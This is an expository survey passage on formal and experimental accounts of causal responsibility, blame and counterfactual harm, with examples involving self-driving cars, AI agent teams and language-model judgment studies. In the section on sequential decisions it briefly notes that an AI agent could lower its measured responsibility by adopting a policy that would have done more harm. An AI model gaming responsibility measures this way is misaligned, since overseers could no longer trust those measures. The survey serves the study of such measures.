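Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering what else he could have done. Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, criticise the omission because psychological theories of blame give a large role to intention and freedom from coercion.

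### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. They measure how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with another action, then discount the result if the other action would have cost the agent more. For an action $a$, an alternative $a'$ and an outcome $\varphi$,

$$db_N(a, a', \varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

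where $\delta$ is the increase in the probability of the outcome (or 0 if there is none) and $c$ is the expected cost of an action. The number $N$ must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger it is, the less the cost matters. The degree of blameworthiness of $a$ is its highest value against any alternative.

The self-driving car sees a drunk man at the kerb and honks. In the invented fleet figures, 20% of drunk pedestrians collide with the car if it honks and 10% if it stays silent. Suppose that braking would cut the risk to 2%, at a cost of 3 units for the delay and the jolted passengers, that honking and silence have no cost, and that $N$ is 10.

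- Compared with staying silent, honking scores (0.20 − 0.10) × 10/10 = 0.10.
- Compared with braking, it scores (0.20 − 0.02) × 7/10 = 0.126.

The car's degree of blameworthiness for the collision is 0.126, the higher figure. If the car had stayed silent, its degree of blameworthiness would have been (0.10 − 0.02) × 7/10 = 0.056, because braking would still have been safer.

The discount explains why we don't usually blame Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. The probability term alone would make Bob fully blameworthy. The formula also assigns blame for each outcome separately. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of survival but do nothing for the other five. Someone who doesn't pull the lever is blameworthy to some degree for that one person's death and not at all for the other five.

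Calculating blameworthiness takes less causal knowledge than calculating the degree of responsibility, because it uses only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions and no counterfactuals. An agent that knows only the effects of its actions could therefore work out before acting how blameworthy each option would make it, but could still be unable to establish afterwards whether it had caused the harm.

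In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, judging moral responsibility also requires knowing about actual causation and intention. Their test for intention is, roughly, whether the agent would have acted differently if its action could not affect the outcome. In one example, Louis, who wants an inheritance, plants a bomb under the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He would not have planted it if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella, though he may be equally blameworthy for both deaths. Applying this test requires knowing what Louis wants, which a causal model of bombs does not include.

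### Dividing blame within a group

The formula for individuals assigns too little blame when many people do harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each believes that his own restraint wouldn't save the fish, and all of them overfish. The formula gives each fisherman a blameworthiness close to zero, although together they destroyed the fishery.

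Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group instead. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by agreeing on fines or installing sensors, and reduce the blame according to how difficult coordinating would have been. The group's blameworthiness is low if the fishermen share no language, because coordinating would be too difficult, and high if they could easily have agreed on a fine.

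The next step is to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern propose three requirements. The shares must add up to the total, renaming members must not change their shares, and a member who adds more to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup in one scenario than in another must not get a smaller share in the first. Only the Shapley value, a method from game theory, meets all three. Each member's share is the amount they add to the blameworthiness of the members ahead of them in a line, averaged over every possible order of the line.

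In the firing squad example, suppose the soldiers fire only because the captain signals, each is certain the other will obey, and refusing carries no penalty. The captain alone could have saved the prisoner, and so could the two soldiers together, so each of these groups has a blameworthiness of 1. One soldier alone has a blameworthiness of 0. The three can join a group in six possible orders. In four of them, the captain joins before at least one of the soldiers and raises the group's blameworthiness from 0 to 1. In the other two, the second soldier to join raises it. The captain's share is therefore 2/3 and each soldier's is 1/6.

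Coercion shifts responsibility from the soldiers to the captain. If the army punishes refusal so severely that the cost discount cuts the soldiers' joint blameworthiness from 1 to 0.2, the captain's share rises to about 0.93 and each soldier's falls to about 0.03. This partly answers Mao and Gratch's complaint, since they also think that a captain who leaves his men little choice should take over some or all of their responsibility.

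Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill all its members favour, because five of them prefer to be seen voting no. One of the five believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes and that each member who joined in social pressure would have raised everyone's chance by five percentage points. On her beliefs, pressure from all seven would have made the bill 45 percentage points more likely to pass. After the cost discount, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her 500 units instead of 2,000, her share would have been 0.120 and the group's total would have stayed the same. If she had thought social pressure less effective, the group's total would have fallen to 0.317, but her share would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more.

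The requirement that the shares add up to the total can be challenged. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots. If he is right, a group's blame cannot always be divided among its members, and in those cases the precise shares calculated with the Shapley value are meaningless.

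### Decisions that follow one another

The examples so far mostly involve one decision per agent. Over a longer sequence, each agent reacts to what others have done, so supposing that one action had been different may change the reasons for the next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem in a general model of several agents who act over time, each with only a partial view of the situation.

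Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause can assign responsibility to someone who had no control over the outcome. Suppose a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the victim's water or in his wine. He chooses the water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the definition, the bodyguard's choice is an actual cause of the death, because if we hold the poison in the wine fixed, antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

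Triantafyllou and colleagues add two requirements. First, the actions that make up the cause, together with any surrounding actions that have to be changed, must include none that are unnecessary. Changing the assassin's choice is enough to save the victim, so this requirement excludes the bodyguard's action. Second, an agent's action can be part of a cause only if, in the imagined alternative, the agent would still have faced that decision with the same information.

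Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that Chockler and Halpern's measure can assign less responsibility to an agent who would have persisted in wrongdoing. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and succeeds at the first. If he would never have used the second chance, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have used it after failing to act the first time, his degree falls to 1/2, because his first act becomes decisive only after one further change, to his later behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count further changes to the agent's own behaviour, so his degree is 1 in both cases. Without such a rule, an AI agent could lower its measured responsibility by following a policy that would have done more harm in the alternative scenario.

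One analysis measured the effect of these differences in 250 games of a card game that a team of two programs had failed to win. Correcting the older definitions where they violated the new requirements changed the programs' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the method, so the usual change may be much smaller. In one five-round draw, the analysis found 19 minimal combinations of changes that would have won the game. Most of the responsibility moved from one program to the other as the method took more details of these combinations into account.

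The experiment was a favorable test of the method, because the researchers knew each player's policy and the random events behind every game, which accident investigators would not know. The researchers also warn that several causal models can fit the same observed probabilities but imply different counterfactuals, the same problem that left the honking car's figure between 50% and 100%. Computing power is another limit, since they searched through all the alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a sampling method, Monte Carlo tree search, to find actual causes with less computation.

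### When a norm decides the case

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) depart further from the causal facts in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider an AI system that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a doctor. When the final diagnosis is wrong, they call the error inevitable if the doctor would have made the same mistake working alone, and avoidable otherwise.

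They tested the scheme on a public set of X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor:

| Would the doctor alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| No | No | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |

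Surprisingly, Qi and colleagues assign responsibility to the AI and the designer for the 83 cases in the middle row, even though flagging them would have changed nothing because the doctor would have got them wrong too. They reason that a responsible AI should always consider that a human might do better, so they judge it by that standard and ignore what would actually have happened. More than half of the 156 errors they assign to the AI's side depend on this standard.

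The norm is reasonable, because an AI cannot know in advance which of its mistakes a doctor would repeat, and it would be odd to excuse its overconfidence because the doctor happened to be no better. But the norm comes from Qi and colleagues' view of what one may expect of an AI, and could not have been derived from data about X-rays. The choice of alternative also matters. If one compares the AI's wrong diagnosis with a correct one, instead of with a request for help, the AI made a difference in all 83 cases.

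### What the causal model does not supply

The honking car example shows how much such choices can change the result. Each row below uses the same causal model and act, and adds the assumption that no sober pedestrian collides with a braking car.

| Alternatives to honking | What the car should have known | $N$ | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The man is drunk | 10 | 0.10 |
| Silence or braking | The man is drunk | 10 | 0.126 |
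| Silence or braking | The man is drunk | 100 | 0.175 |
| Silence or braking | Only that 20% of pedestrians are drunk | 10 | 0.025 |
| Silence | Only that 20% of pedestrians are drunk | 10 | 0 |

The last row is 0 because honking is slightly safer than silence for a car that cannot tell who is drunk.

A causal model can predict the outcome of each alternative, but it does not determine which alternatives to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner encounter this problem when they move from blame to praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula gives Bob full credit for Tom's survival because Bob could have shot him. To avoid this, they compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, such as doing nothing, but someone has to choose the default.

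The knowledge expected of each party also comes from outside the causal model. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that the drive home is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not let that belief excuse the driver. Their formula can be used with whatever probabilities one considers appropriate. They describe the size of the discount for cost as "somewhat subjective" and expect $N$ to vary with the situation.

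A court, a regulator or an engineer has to settle all three. The formulas are still useful because they separate these choices from the facts. Two investigators who disagree about the car can find out whether they disagree about how drunk people react to horns or about how much delay a passenger should accept for a stranger's safety. Experiments could resolve only the first disagreement.

### Could an AI bear responsibility itself?

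All of this concerns assigning responsibility. Beckers asks when an AI system would bear it, and proposes three conditions:

1. The AI had control over its action.
2. The action caused the outcome, in the sense of his own definition.
3. The AI believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Either another action would have made the outcome less likely, or another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the AI less likely to be its cause.

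The second half of the last condition covers a firing squad in which every soldier is certain that the others will shoot. No soldier raised the probability of death by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, so Beckers concludes that their approach would make nobody responsible, which he finds unacceptable. His own condition makes each soldier responsible, because each could have avoided taking part in the killing by not shooting, and this would not have made the death more likely.

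Beckers gives priority to the outcome for good reason. In one of his examples, an assassin can switch on a detonator, which makes an explosion certain, or leave it off, which gives the bomb a 60% chance of exploding. Because of the wiring, his choice has a 40% probability of being a cause of the explosion if he switches the detonator on, and a 60% probability if he leaves it off. An agent that cared only about not being a cause of the explosion would switch the detonator on.

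The self-driving car could meet these conditions if it honked as its program directed, the honk startled the man into the road, and staying silent would have been better by the car's own estimates. Beckers deliberately sets a low bar. He wants a definition that applies to current systems, and he treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

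Beckers's conditions are easy to meet mainly because the first counts any action that results from the correct operation of an AI's program as under the AI's control. He sets the debate about free will aside, so his conditions will not persuade anyone who thinks that debate is decisive, or anyone who shares Deborah Johnson's view of artificial entities.

A different objection is that bearing responsibility means being answerable to other people. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that until recently anything that could give reasons for its actions could also be held to account, so people could use the ability to give reasons as a test of whether something could be held to account. Language models can produce reasons, so the test no longer shows whether there is anyone to hold to account. Someone replying to the post argues that there isn't, because a language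 model cannot make amends or suffer a penalty and has no continuing existence as a coherent thing.

Some of these obstacles look practical, since a company could give an AI agent a lasting memory and a fund for compensating its victims. But the company would have supplied the money, so it is unclear in what sense the agent would be paying. Despite this objection, Beckers's conditions can still describe which actions an AI is responsible for in his limited sense, but meeting them does not give an injured person anyone to claim against. Beckers notes that people can be responsible for things they did not cause, as a captain is for everything that happens on the ship. Qi and colleagues assign 156 X-ray errors jointly to the AI and the designer of its flagging mechanism, but only the designer could answer a patient's complaint.

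## How well AI systems assign responsibility

An agent's responsibility often has no single correct value, so most researchers compare an AI system's answers with people's judgments. People can be wrong or unfair, so an answer that matches theirs isn't necessarily right. But an AI system that assigns credit and blame on a different basis from its human colleagues may be hard for them to work with.

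### How people judge

People often judge causes by imagining what would have happened without them. Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues asked participants whether one ball had caused another to go through a goal. They explain the answers with a counterfactual simulation model, a program that uses a rough simulation of physics to replay the scene without the first ball. The program runs many replays with small variations and counts how often the result changes. The more certain people are that the second ball would have missed the goal without the first, the more strongly they call the first ball a cause.

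Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, extended this idea from balls to social behaviour. Participants watched a simple computer game in which a player called Red tries to reach a star before time runs out. Another player, Blue, can move boxes, which Red cannot, and is trying either to help Red or to hinder it. Wu and colleagues predict how responsible people will hold Blue for the result from two quantities:

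$$R = \alpha + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 C$$

Here $I$ is how sure people are that Blue intended the result, $C$ is how sure they are that the result would have been different without Blue, and the other terms are weights fitted to the ratings. A program can estimate $I$ by comparing Blue's moves with those a helper or a hinderer would make. It can estimate $C$ by removing Blue from the game and having Red play on alone many times.

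In two of the games, participants were about equally sure that Blue meant to help, and Red reached the star both times. They held Blue more responsible in the game where Red couldn't have reached it alone. In another game, Blue tried to block Red and failed, and participants gave Blue little responsibility for Red's success.

The formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.93 in the first experiment, where 1 would be a perfect match. Intention alone gave 0.90, so adding the counterfactual improved the prediction only a little. Adding it helped more in a second experiment, in which Blue could deceive Red, for instance by picking up a box as if to clear the way and then leaving it where it was. The correlation there was 0.83 for intention alone, 0.86 for the counterfactual alone and 0.92 for the two together. Although the combined formula predicted the average ratings well,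 it best described only 14 of the 50 individual participants in the second experiment. The others seem to have relied mainly on one factor.

People also hold the victim responsible when the victim should have known better. In a third experiment, some participants saw Red fail in a single round, while others first saw a round that showed whether Blue was a helper or a hinderer. Those who had seen the earlier round rated Red's responsibility at 73 out of 100, compared with 44 for those who hadn't. They also rated Blue's responsibility lower, at 50 compared with 60. To predict the ratings of Red, Wu and colleagues had to simulate a different alternative, in which Red had correctly learned whether Blue was a helper or a hinderer.

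Effort was a worse guide than intention in these games, because Blue could work just as hard to hinder as to help. On a team whose members all want the same result, effort is a better sign of how willing someone is to contribute, and people give it a lot of weight.

### Judging by output

Suppose Ann and Ben try to lift a box that weighs 5 units. Ann can lift at most 2 units and tries her hardest. Ben can lift 8 but uses only a quarter of his strength, so he also contributes 2. The box stays on the ground, and most people would blame Ben.

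In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave problems of this kind to OpenAI's language models GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. Each of the 55 scenarios stated the two contestants' strength (the most force they could exert), their effort (the fraction of that strength they used) and the resulting force, along with the weight of the box and whether they lifted it. The models rated each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10. People had judged the same scenarios in earlier experiments.

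To find out what the ratings depended on, the researchers compared them with seven formulas, which psychologists call cognitive models. Three of these use only what a contestant actually did or was: force, strength or effort. Another three ask whether a different level of effort could have changed the result, counting the contestant's own effort, the partner's, or both. The seventh averages the effort formula with the one that considers what both contestants could have done. For Ann and Ben, the main formulas give these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

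| Basis for blame | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Same as Ben | Same as Ann |
| Effort held back | 0 | 0.75 |
| What both could have changed | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Average of the last two | 0.04 | 0.84 |

In the third row, Ben needed to raise his effort from 25% to at least 37.5% for the box to move. Of the higher effort levels, 84% would have been enough, so his chance of changing the result was 0.84. Ann was already at full effort, so her chance was 0. Each person's score is the average of their own chance and one minus their partner's, which makes Ben's (0.84 + 1)/2 and Ann's (0 + 0.16)/2.

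People's ratings matched the averaged formula closely, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The three language models' ratings depended on how much force each contestant exerted. When two contestants exerted equal force, the models rated them about equally, while people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame to the stronger one, who had held back. When two contestants made equal effort, people rated them about the same, but the models favoured the one who produced more force.

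In a follow-up, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?*, tested ten language models from three companies. Force was the best overall explanation for seven of them. Correlations for six of the ten show where the difference from people lies:

| Language model | Failures: force | Failures: averaged formula | Successes: force | Successes: averaged formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
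| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The two formulas fit judgments about successes about equally well, so those results give little evidence of which basis a language model used. The evidence that language models judge by force comes mostly from failures. In those cases, the judgments of GPT-4, GPT-4o and the larger Llama models clearly followed the force formula, while those of the Qwen models followed neither formula well. Larger language models agreed more with people about failures, but the force formula still fit most of them best.

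The smallest Qwen model scored −0.78, which means it tended to assign more blame to the contestants who had lifted more, as if it were assigning credit. GPT-3.5 did the same to a lesser degree (−0.38). Part of the improvement with size may therefore come from larger models no longer confusing blame with credit.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that the gap in failures may also arise because language models are worse at judging whether more effort would have turned a failure into a success than whether less effort would have turned a success into a failure. They also consider simpler explanations. Internet text may emphasise results over effort, or language models may be able to reason about these alternatives but not use them when assigning blame.

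An experiment on rewards at least partly favours the last two explanations. Xiang and colleagues asked the three OpenAI models how large a bonus each contestant should get. People's bonuses followed actual effort almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes. The effort figure was given in the question, so matching people's bonuses required no counterfactual reasoning. The language models still rewarded force, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

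Paying for output gives a team poor feedback, although it is a defensible policy and many employers follow it. Like Pearl's footballers, a team that wants to do better next time needs to know whose choice to change, and a judge who blames Ann and Ben equally doesn't identify this. Only more effort from Ben would have worked, so the team should tell him to try harder and leave Ann alone.

All ten language models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered with a single number without writing out any reasoning first. Newer models have since taken harder tests of responsibility attribution, which means judging how responsible each agent is for an outcome.

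### What newer models take into account

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with 7,639 questions about who is responsible or to blame for something bad. Some come from controlled scenarios adapted from psychology, and others from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one of them. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the strike do. The platoon leader chooses that building anyway. The model has to rate each man's responsibility and blame separately, as high, medium, low or none.

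Two psychology experts answered every question. Yu and colleagues kept the 87% on which the experts agreed, then tested 32 language models. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the companies' smaller, cheaper ones, so the results may understate what their best models can do.

No model came close to matching the experts. xAI's Grok 4.3 had the best overall score, giving the same answer as the experts on 58% of questions. The 32 models averaged 43% for responsibility and 40% for blame. Answering "high" to every responsibility question would also have scored 43%.

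The models did better at ranking the people within a scenario. Grok 4.3's rankings correlated with the experts' at 0.70 for blame and 0.55 for responsibility. A model can rank the platoon leader above the general for blame and still rate the general's blame "medium" where the experts rate it "low". The ranking may be more useful to a team that needs to know whose decision to look at first.

Prompting models to think more had mixed effects. Yu and colleagues tried four prompts, which asked for an immediate answer, a step-by-step analysis, a first answer followed by a review, or an answer that considered five factors psychologists have linked to responsibility. With the five-factor prompt, accuracy on blame rose from 51% to 58% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but fell from 50% to 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Listing the factors evidently doesn't ensure that a model weighs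 them as people do.

The five factors also allowed a look inside the models:

- Intention: did the person perform the action deliberately? (This is a weaker condition than wanting the harm.)
- Voluntariness: was the person free of coercion and pressure?
- Foreknowledge: did the person foresee the outcome, or should they have?
- Controllability: did the person have the means to prevent it?
- Obligation: did the person have a duty to prevent it?

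Yu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, just before the models answered. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each factor from that activity. Random guessing would be right half the time. On the three larger models, probes for intention and obligation were right nearly 90% of the time, even on types of scenario not used in training. Probes for foreknowledge were less accurate. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to about chance. In the larger models, the probes mostly did better than a classifier given only the scenario's text.

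A model may contain information that it never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing its internal activity changed its judgments. For example, they shifted the activity in the direction that the probe associated with more intention and checked whether the model judged more harshly. To pass, a shift had to move the judgment the expected way on more than half of the questions. It also had to outperform a shift of the same size in a random direction and another in a direction learned from shuffled labels.

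Intention and obligation passed the test in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the push was applied 60% or 80% of the way through the network. Controllability, the factor closest to the counterfactual question of whether this person could have prevented the harm, passed least often. This fits the finding that language models neglect what Ben could have done, but it is thin evidence for that link, because a factor can fail such a strict test and still have influence, and because these five models are much smaller than those people would consult about blame. The models also judge responsibility poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38% on the responsibility questions, less than it would have scored by always answering "high", although its internal activity clearly indicated who had acted deliberately and who had a duty to act.

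### From responsibility to consequences

People usually assign responsibility in order to act on it, for example by awarding a bonus, demanding an apology or deciding who goes without. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examined this step from judgment to action, using a dilemma from earlier research with human participants. In the dilemma, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B's drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet may have contributed to the disease.

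The researchers tested twelve language models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven of these can work as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers tested those seven both with and without this reasoning, making 19 versions in all.

The language models and people gave almost identical average ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. The versions without reasoning rated B less responsible than people did for getting the disease and for missing out on the kidney, while the versions with reasoning stayed close to people on both. Turning reasoning on raised the ratings in five of the seven model families, by more than 0.7 points on average for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash. The ratings from Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite barely changed or fell slightly.

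The researchers then asked who should get the kidney. Among people, 68% gave it to Patient A and most of the rest preferred to choose at random. Model versions with reasoning gave it to Patient A 9% of the time, and those without reasoning did so 25% of the time. The models' most common answer by far was to choose at random. They also rated deciding by Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest to people overall, gave the kidney to Patient B about 20% of the time, which hardly any person did.

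Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable commitment to equal treatment, in which the language models judge B responsible but do not penalize B for it. They point out that the models still preferred the random option when it was reworded as a coin flip, and that the preference also appeared for lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. They also examined the written reasoning in cases where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose the random option. In most of these passages, the model mentioned B's responsibility but set it aside on grounds of fairness.

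The written reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. The researchers also argue that training with human feedback, which discourages answers that look discriminatory, can't explain the whole pattern, since the models' answers explicitly describe behaviour-based allocation as unfair. But the same training could have produced those statements. The result shows that similar judgments of responsibility can accompany very different decisions. That difference doesn't clearly mean the language models are wrong, since ethicists disagree about whether patients' past behaviour should count.

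The language models' responsibility ratings depended more on what the patient knew than people's ratings did. The models' ratings of B fell sharply if B had no way of learning about the risk, while people's hardly moved. The models treated a patient who could easily have found out about the risk much like one who knew, just as a court might not excuse a doctor for failing to read the medical literature. They also excused a patient who had been falsely reassured, whether by a person or by an AI agent. In this respect they were closer than people to the formal definitions of blame.

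### Tracing failures in teams of AI agents

People can sometimes rerun software to check a judgment about responsibility, which they can't do with the cases of drinkers and generals. Companies increasingly build teams of language-model agents in which, for example, one plans, another searches the web and another writes code. When the team gives a wrong answer, an engineer has to find the mistake in a long log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could find it instead.

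The Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 teams of AI agents. For each failure, human annotators identified the agent responsible and its decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the but-for test applied to a log. As in the firing squad example, the test fails when two errors were each enough to ruin the answer, because correcting either one alone would not have led to success.

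The best method identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases but the step where the failure originated in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. The reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, weren't accurate enough to be useful either, though both now have successors. Finding the step matters in practice because an engineer who knows only that the web-search agent was at fault still has to read everything it did.

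Later methods make the counterfactual explicit. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model follow Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. The model infers the hidden reasons behind an agent's action, proposes a minimal correction, and predicts whether the task would then have succeeded. Accuracy at naming the step at fault rose from 17% to 47% on the part of Who&When with automatically generated teams, and from 12% to 29% on the harder part, with teams that people had designed.

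The gains are large, but their cause is unclear. A three-step prompt also makes a language model go through the log in a more orderly way, which could help even if its counterfactual predictions were poor. The model also only predicts how the corrected run would go, without the task being rerun. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses actual reruns to prepare its training data. It replaces a suspect action in a failed run, lets the agents continue and checks whether the task now succeeds. A small language model trained on the results did better on Who&When than much larger general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reruns aren't always reliable, though, because language-model agents act partly at random and a second attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. They are also impossible after some failures, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account.

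### When one of the parties is an AI

People increasingly have to judge cases in which an AI system took part in the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which a user and an AI system together bring about the hacking of bank accounts. They varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame from 0 to 100:

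| What each party decided | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed mainly the user when the user chose the method, even though the AI carried out the theft, and mainly the AI when the AI chose the method. It made no significant difference whether the AI also chose the goal. Participants seem to have mainly blamed whoever freely decided on the hacking. But even when the AI chose both the goal and the method, they gave the user about half the maximum blame rating.

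Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave similar answers for the user and the AI, but their blame ratings for the two differed by almost 40 points, so the difference each party made can't explain the gap. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under the user's control. In an earlier study with two humans, participants generally treated the person who carried out the act as the actual cause, perhaps because a human accomplice can refuse.

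Participants also assigned responsibility differently when the story included more parties. They gave a large causal role to the AI's developer, even though the developer was furthest from the theft. This reduced the user's perceived role but not the AI's. When the story divided the AI into a language model and the software that let it take actions, participants considered the software the greater cause.

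Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles of the human and the AI. In one version, the AI told a human to make money by hacking banks, and the human did it. In another, the AI asked only for money, and the human thought of the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had made the same decision or carried out the same act. Results from other research are mixed. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the automated system more than the human, while in a study set in agriculture, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision.

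A formula that uses only the causal structure would give the same score to a human and an AI in the same role. A language model that had learned to match people's judgments perfectly would score them differently, and would be more lenient towards the AI in the bank case.

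## Foreseeing consequences and avoiding harm

Judgments of responsibility are made after the outcome is known, but to avoid harm, an agent has to use its causal model before it acts. It predicts the consequences of each available action, compares them with a baseline, and then chooses.

Most methods for avoiding harm compare an action with a baseline, but researchers disagree about what the baseline should be. Suppose the self-driving car that sees a drunk man at the kerb predicts a 20% chance of a collision if it honks, 10% if it stays silent and 2% if it brakes. If the baseline is silence, honking adds 10 percentage points of risk and braking removes 8. If the baseline is what a careful driver would do, which is to brake, the same predictions mean that silence adds 8 points, and a car that merely drives past has put the man in danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness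 avoids this problem by comparing an action with every alternative.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Average outcomes can hide harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A saves 60% of those who would otherwise have died and harms nobody. Treatment B kills a random 20% of patients and saves the rest. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but B kills some patients who would have survived without treatment.

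| Of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that compares only survival rates has no reason to prefer one treatment over the other. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment A, because treatment B kills ten people who would have lived without treatment.

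Their definition of harm compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, in this case no treatment. Leaving out the patient's circumstances to keep the notation short, the harm done by action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes it might have had, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The maximum keeps cases in which the person would have done worse under the default action from offsetting cases in which they would have done better. The cases in which they would have done worse are counted separately, as benefit.

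Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0. A patient whom B kills had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5. A doctor can calculate the expected harm before treating anyone. B kills 20% of patients, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A never kills, so its expected harm is 0. The expected benefit is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is how much each treatment improves on the 50% survival rate of untreated patients. An agent that maximises survival is willing to cause one more death whenever doing so saves one more life.

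A harm-averse agent instead maximises $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7. The agent can still accept some harm if the benefit is large enough. If an improved version of B killed only a random 10%, it would save 90% of patients with an expected harm of 0.05, and the agent would prefer it to A for any $\lambda$ below 2.

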